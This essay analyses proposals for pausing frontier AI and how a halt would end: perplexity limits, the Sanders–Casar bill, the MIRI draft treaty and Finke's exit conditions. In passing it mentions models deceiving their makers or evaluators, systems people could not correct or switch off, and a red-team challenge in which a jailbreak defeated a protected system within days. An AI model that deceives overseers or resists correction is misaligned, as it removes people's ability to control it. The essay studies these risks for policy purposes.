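Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed turning these ideas into law, with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would require a way to measure the pace of development, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three candidates: how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The first comes closest to measuring recursive self-improvement, but someone still has to decide what share of the work is too much.

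Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at that time, according to a passage from the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

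Lifland (2026) was less impressed by the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. During the delay, Anthropic continues smaller experiments and its competitors continue all their work. In early November, ABC News had reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

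Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how long safety research will take. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

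### Perplexity as a limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a number that developers could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so companies should track how well it predicts. The usual measure is perplexity, or its logarithm. The tester shows the model a text it has not seen and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens,

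log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower score is better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. A concrete milestone would mark that point, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

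Pachocki's example includes both a trigger for the limit and a condition for lifting it, and the companies under the limit could do the work needed to lift it, as the biologists did after Asilomar. But the example is not yet specific enough to serve as a test. The companies would have to agree whether a successor to today's monitors must be only slightly better or good enough to catch a model that is trying to deceive its makers.

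The limit would also need to be precise. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trend lines to the scores OpenAI released for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the old pace, OpenAI would have taken about 11 months to cross a window as wide as Pachocki's. At the new pace it would take about seven weeks, so a disagreement between companies over the second decimal place would amount to a disagreement over whether to train the next model.

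Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total log loss of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 320. Their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.63, and only the second model has passed the proposed window. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. The companies would also need to test on the same text, since OpenAI used material from its own codebase.

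A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI made its models far more capable through later stages of training, including teaching them to reason at length. A limit based on perplexity would have missed most of that progress. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity worth tracking and calls on Anthropic to publish its scores.

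Anthropic did so four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and called this one an excellent research tool. But he wrote that, as the basis for a limit, it leaves out much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

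Companies normally want a good score on a benchmark, but under a limit they would have a reason to game the test for a bad one. A developer could keep text resembling the test out of its training data, so that the model predicts everything well except the test. Or it could stop the first stage just short of the limit and use the rest of its compute for reinforcement learning, while still complying with the rule. Embedded evaluators might notice the first trick. Catching the second would require another measurement, which may be why Pachocki wrote "and other measurements".

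### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that treats superintelligence and other advanced AI differently. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its two main provisions:

| | Superintelligence | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What would be illegal | Developing or deploying it | Developing it during the pause |
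| How long | Permanently | Until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a review process |
| What would end it | A new act of Congress | Action by the agency |

A person who broke either rule could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its legal existence.

Sanders and Casar's ban has no exit condition. It would stay in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe or the public wanted it, so nobody would have to define scientific consensus or measure public buy-in. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement of this kind. Some of the bill's supporters seem less sure that a ban should be permanent. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future" and an OpenAI researcher who thought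 superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong.

The bill's permanent ban is broadly defined. It covers any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. FLI's statement was about AI that outperforms all humans at essentially everything. Today's best models already beat most people at mathematics, programming and translation, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban applies to products on sale now. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, which models have shown in tests for years. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI. If he and Sanders want to exempt existing models, they will need a narrower definition.

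The pause on advanced AI ends once a Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has issued rules. Anyone can check whether this has happened, and no country, company or church has to approve of AI first. But the condition doesn't cover the quality of the rules. An administration eager to beat China could publish a few undemanding pages in its first month and end the pause, while one that wanted a longer pause could leave the rules unfinished. As with nuclear waste in California, the companies under the pause could not meet the condition themselves, because only the government can write the rules.

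Congress could reduce both risks by listing what the rules must contain and setting a deadline after which legislators must vote on whether the pause continues. Even after the pause, the department would keep control over individual systems. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

Some people in the technology industry told Casar that the United States should not impose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one. A country that refused to agree therefore could not block the American pause, though foreign developers could continue their work in the meantime. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposes the idea.

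### Who chooses the threshold

Choosing any of these thresholds is partly a moral decision. Llama 3.1 is classed as posing a systemic risk under EU law but falls below California's threshold for a frontier model, and nothing about the model itself explains the difference. Unlike Californian legislators, European legislators were willing to burden more companies in order to miss fewer dangerous models.

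These thresholds are still useful. People don't suddenly become wise at eighteen, but a fixed voting age is better than debating each voter's judgment at the polling station. Legislators can set a threshold by majority vote without agreeing on the reasons for it, and they don't have to repeat the debate for each new model.

Who makes the choice matters more when the threshold is a level of risk. If evaluators put the chance that a new system causes a catastrophe at 1%, someone with a fatal illness that the system might cure could reasonably accept that risk, while the parents of a healthy child could reasonably refuse it. At present, the companies mostly decide for both. Casar objected to this, telling reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

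A test of danger also does not show whether a use is acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the abortion drug mifepristone in 2000 after trials of its safety and effectiveness. More than 25 years later, Americans still disagree about whether doctors should prescribe it, and another trial would change few minds. An AI model could likewise pass every test for weapons and misalignment and still help a government watch its citizens or an employer dismiss half its staff. Amodei accepts part of this. In his November essay, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

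For most AI systems, governments can deal with the two questions separately. They can let a company build a model that passes its safety tests and then restrict particular uses by law, as the European Union did with social scoring. They can change those laws if people change their minds. This would not work for a system that people could no longer correct or switch off, because its builder would have decided for everyone else how much risk to take and perhaps what the system was for.

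## How proposed AI treaties would end a halt

Most AI rules in force belong to a single legislature or company, which can relax them alone. Governments that halted AI development by treaty would need a way to agree on when to resume it. Proposals for such treaties mostly cover how to start and enforce the halt, but two describe how it would end in enough detail to compare. A government that withholds its consent would keep the halt in place under one and could end it under the other.

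### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a full treaty of fifteen articles as one way to carry out the prohibition that FLI's 2025 statement called for. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

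Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would any fixed compute threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years and would escape monitoring. Members would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduces the compute needed to train it. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

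An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its first members. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would act by "unanimous consensus", and the two countries might remain its only members. A technical body would handle the details, subject to a veto by either country.

| Change | Who can make it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
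| Raise or lower a compute limit | The technical body | The old limit stays |
| Change a limit in an emergency | The head of the technical body, for 30 days | The old limit returns after 30 days |
| Amend the treaty, including its ban on superintelligence | The Executive Council | The treaty stays as it is |
| Leave the treaty | Any member, with 12 months' notice | The member may go, but without its large clusters of AI chips |

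Development could resume in two steps. The technical body could raise the compute limit until it no longer restricted anyone, as long as neither government vetoed the change. But building a superintelligence would still be illegal. Article II defines superintelligence by its abilities, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Even a perfectly safe superintelligence would presumably meet that definition, so both governments would have to amend the treaty before anyone could build one.

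Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote on the halt. The public and the scientific community would have no vote either, although FLI wanted both to be satisfied before governments lifted a ban.

The draft treaty's articles contain no test for ending the halt. The technical body would examine new models to learn how capable a given amount of training makes them. This would help it set the limits but would not establish whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues discuss conditions for lifting the restrictions only in the accompanying paper, as things leaders "may" want. These include a field of alignment research with a record of success over several years, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop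 AI with due caution. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first. Because nothing in the treaty binds them to these conditions, the American and Chinese governments could ignore them and resume development after a year. They could also accept them all and then disagree for decades about whether the world had met them.

Scher and colleagues made the restrictions hard to relax so that the treaty could withstand short-term pressure. They expect the halt to last decades if necessary, because nobody knows how difficult alignment is and a five-year pause might be too short. They also admit that the halt may fail sooner. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

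The alignment researchers would have to build their record of success mostly on models below the limit. This is a version of Dean Ball's objection that a ban prevents anyone from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. The draft partly addresses the objection by letting the technical body allow larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, unless one of the two governments vetoed them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but does not write on its behalf, considers this one of the trickiest parts of any halt. He warns that international restraint tends to concentrate power, especially if it leaves room for safety research and for approving further development. Under the MIRI draft, Washington and Beijing would hold the power to approve.

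A country that left the treaty would have to destroy its large chip clusters or move them abroad to a place the Executive Council approved. If the United States left, China could therefore veto the place. A superpower determined to leave would more likely keep its chips, and the halt would then depend on what the other superpower was willing to do. Article XII allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities.

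Engineers might one day build protections into the chips themselves to enforce the limits, which would make cheating harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) does not treat this as a substitute for agreement. Members would keep renegotiating how large a cluster of chips without these protections to allow, and would need "some form of consensus" each time. They could permit larger clusters if oversight worked well or AI turned out to be less dangerous than they had feared. Nothing in the hardware could stop a country with its own chip factories from making chips without the protections.

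### How other treaties end

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a similar compute limit but assumes weaker enforcement. The members, China and the NATO countries, cannot switch off one another's chips, and the main deterrent to cheating is damage to their reputation. Finke expects them to raise the limit in steps instead of ending the halt all at once.

In one survey of arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, none set out criteria for ending the treaty because it had done its job. They mostly deal with members who want to leave before then. The 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals was to run for 15 years, with an optional five-year extension. The 1972 treaty on missile defences had no time limit, but the United States withdrew in 2002, saying that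 the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, notice from one country ended the treaty for everybody, and Japan gave that notice in 1934.

Many supporters of an AI halt expect, or at least hope, that research will make superintelligence safe, and they want to build it afterwards. They have no model to copy when setting criteria for ending the halt, because arms negotiators did not expect research to make nuclear warheads harmless and so had little need for such criteria.

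### Finke's tests and candidates

Finke judges an exit condition by four tests, from most to least important:

1. Accuracy: the condition holds when the risks have really been dealt with, even if interested parties try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
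4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

This ranking assumes that governments fear AI as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and so will accept intrusive inspections and untried arrangements. It also assumes that they expect AI to make them much richer, and so will not want to wait longer than they have to. Both assumptions make accuracy more valuable. Finke did not derive the ranking from a formal model, and he probably places verifiability too low. If members cannot verify that an accurate condition has been met, they will argue about it, and their positions will depend on whether they prefer the halt or the race.

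He graded seven kinds of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
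| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The parties to a treaty without an exit condition can still end it, because international law lets them end any treaty if they all consent. But this gives each party a veto, so the halt could continue after the danger has passed. A fixed time limit could end the halt while the danger remains. Companies that expected the treaty to lapse could also spend its last years preparing to race, and lobbyists would know exactly when to pressure governments.

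Many treaties let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Finke would require four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond before the data centre was ready. The 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft would be too long for that, but MIRI's coalition would try to keep the country from getting the chips.

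Members could also end the halt once AI causes little harm. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them involving malicious actors. But anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents deliberately, and a year with few incidents from today's models is poor evidence about far more capable ones, so even a medium grade for accuracy seems too high.

A treaty could also lift the halt once governments have created a single global AI project. This would end the race between companies, but the people running the project would still need to know when it was safe to continue. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

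Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. This category includes agreement among experts and solutions to particular technical problems. Members could ask for a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, though many developers treat that as out of reach. They could also ask for a complete explanation of a system's outputs in terms people understand, or for a system that skilled attackers cannot misuse. The last is the easiest to test, but Finke gives an example of a misleading test. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the challenge was opened to the public, several people found one within five days. If treaty members had accepted the first result, they would have relaxed the halt because of a defence that soon failed.

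### A five-year halt with conditions to follow

Finke recommends choosing the exit conditions after the halt begins. Members would halt development for five years and set up an organisation to propose the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social upheaval. If the members could not agree on conditions in that time, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

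Finke takes the idea from the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985 governments agreed to study the problem, and two years later they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict the chemicals causing it. Manufacturers could keep selling those chemicals while governments talked. Finke would instead restrict AI companies from the start, which would give them a good reason to help find workable conditions.

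It also gives them, and any government on their side, a reason to wait for the deadline. An extension requires agreement, so a government that wants to resume could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse to extend. NATO's 32 members and China make 33 parties. If each independently had a 95% chance of accepting a set of conditions, the chance that all would accept is about 18%. Allies do not decide independently, so the true chance might be much higher, but one important refusal would still block agreement. Finke suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement suffices. This would help, although the excluded members would have to trust that group with a decision that affects them just as much.

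Under Finke's treaty, development resumes after five years by default, whereas under MIRI's it never does. A government afraid of being stuck in a permanent halt would sign Finke's more readily. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone should prefer MIRI's, since a deadline doesn't make the technology safer.

### A council of experts

Finke also considers letting members appoint a council of AI safety experts, whose approval would relax the halt. He suggests asking the council how likely human extinction is over about the next 25 years, with and without the halt. As written, his proposal would end the halt if the halt made extinction substantially less likely, but he must mean the reverse.

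To see how much the design of the council matters, suppose that it has 12 members and that governments have agreed to resume development once the risk of doing so is below 1%. After ten years, the experts give these estimates:

| Number of experts | Estimated risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 2 | 20% |

Eight of the 12 experts think the risk is low enough, so the halt would end under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule, but not under a three-quarters rule or unanimity. If the council combined their estimates instead of voting, the halt would end using the median (0.8%) but continue using the average (about 4.1%).

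The choice of experts matters as much as the voting rule. If one of the experts who said 0.8% retired and her successor said 3%, a two-thirds rule would keep the halt in place. Suppose the United States and China each appoint six members. Under unanimity, either government could prolong the halt by appointing one reliably pessimistic member. Under majority rule, a government that wanted to end the halt could appoint six optimists and would then have to persuade only one of the other six members. Choosing members by lottery would make this harder, but somebody would still have to decide who qualifies. Engineers who build AI would probably give lower estimates than people who study how it could go wrong.

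Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any exit condition, whatever its purpose, and other parties to work to keep the halt in place. Companies could offer the experts jobs or fund their laboratories. A country that had fallen behind might want the halt to last until it caught up, and could stage an incident shortly before a vote. Experts whose institutes exist because of the halt would also have a reason to prolong it.

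Regular votes also give the council repeated chances to end the halt by mistake. Suppose the council votes every year while superintelligence is still dangerous, and each vote has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring superintelligence safe. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 64%. The actual figure would be lower, because the same experts would often repeat the same judgement. The council may be unable to correct a mistaken decision to resume, whereas it can correct a mistaken decision to wait at its next meeting. Requiring a second, separately chosen panel to agree would reduce the 64% to about 5% on the same assumptions, but would also prolong the halt when superintelligence was safe.

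Governments might not accept the council's verdict. They could be more or less cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI. Finke thinks they would see a binding council as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to join. If the council only gave advice, governments could reject it, as the whaling commission did in 1993 when it turned down a formula that its scientists had unanimously recommended.

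Experts would find narrower questions easier to answer, because judging whether somebody has solved a stated problem is much easier than estimating the chance of extinction. Finke compares this approach to the Millennium Prize Problems, a published list of unsolved problems in mathematics. But people would still have to agree that a similar list for AI was complete, and Finke does not claim that any of his technical conditions would be sufficient by itself. As a first step, he proposes surveying American and Chinese experts. He expects contradictory answers for now and more agreement as the risks become clearer.

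### When a halt serves a country's own interest

A treaty cannot hold a superpower that badly wants to leave, so a halt would probably last only as long as the leading countries preferred it to a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used game theory to work out when they would. One of them is Anthony Aguirre of FLI, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, two countries each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends mainly on four quantities:

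- the capability gap, which is how far one country is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, where a safe winner receives 1 and a safe loser 1 − *W*;
- the cost of losing control, *C*, which both countries bear and which the model measures against the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes a lead less decisive when it is high.

Racing makes a country faster, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and still wins has none.

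Take two equally advanced countries with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, its chance rises to about 82%, but the expected value of winning falls to 0.85 − 0.15*C*. It therefore gains by racing only if

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) > 0.5,

which requires *C* to be below about 1.6. So if losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, each country should pause as long as the other does. To make pausing worthwhile even while the other races, *C* must be above about 8.9. Between these figures the countries are in a stag hunt, and each should do what it expects the other to do. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the two figures to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither country can then be confident that racing will win.

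If one country is well ahead, the model has another possible outcome. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the trailing country races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

Carlsmith also thinks the race could be a stag hunt, but cautions that a government that does not believe in the danger may race whatever the other side does. The outcome therefore depends on how large governments believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. They accept that competition still dominates, and the trend is less steady than they suggest, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Their model also simplifies the race considerably by treating each country as a single decision-maker, giving both the same view of *C*, and ending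 the race as soon as one of them succeeds.

Under the same formulas, a halt could become less stable as safety research succeeds. If research reduced the risk from racing from 15% to 5%, *C* would have to be above about 2.9, instead of 1.6, for a country to keep pausing alongside its rival. A government might then leave the treaty before the experts were satisfied, because racing had become safe enough for its own purposes.

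The model also assumes that pausing removes the danger completely. If two countries pause, one of them still wins, and it never loses control of its superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues therefore assume that the halt will end at the right time, but neither MIRI nor Finke has worked out how to end a halt at the right time.
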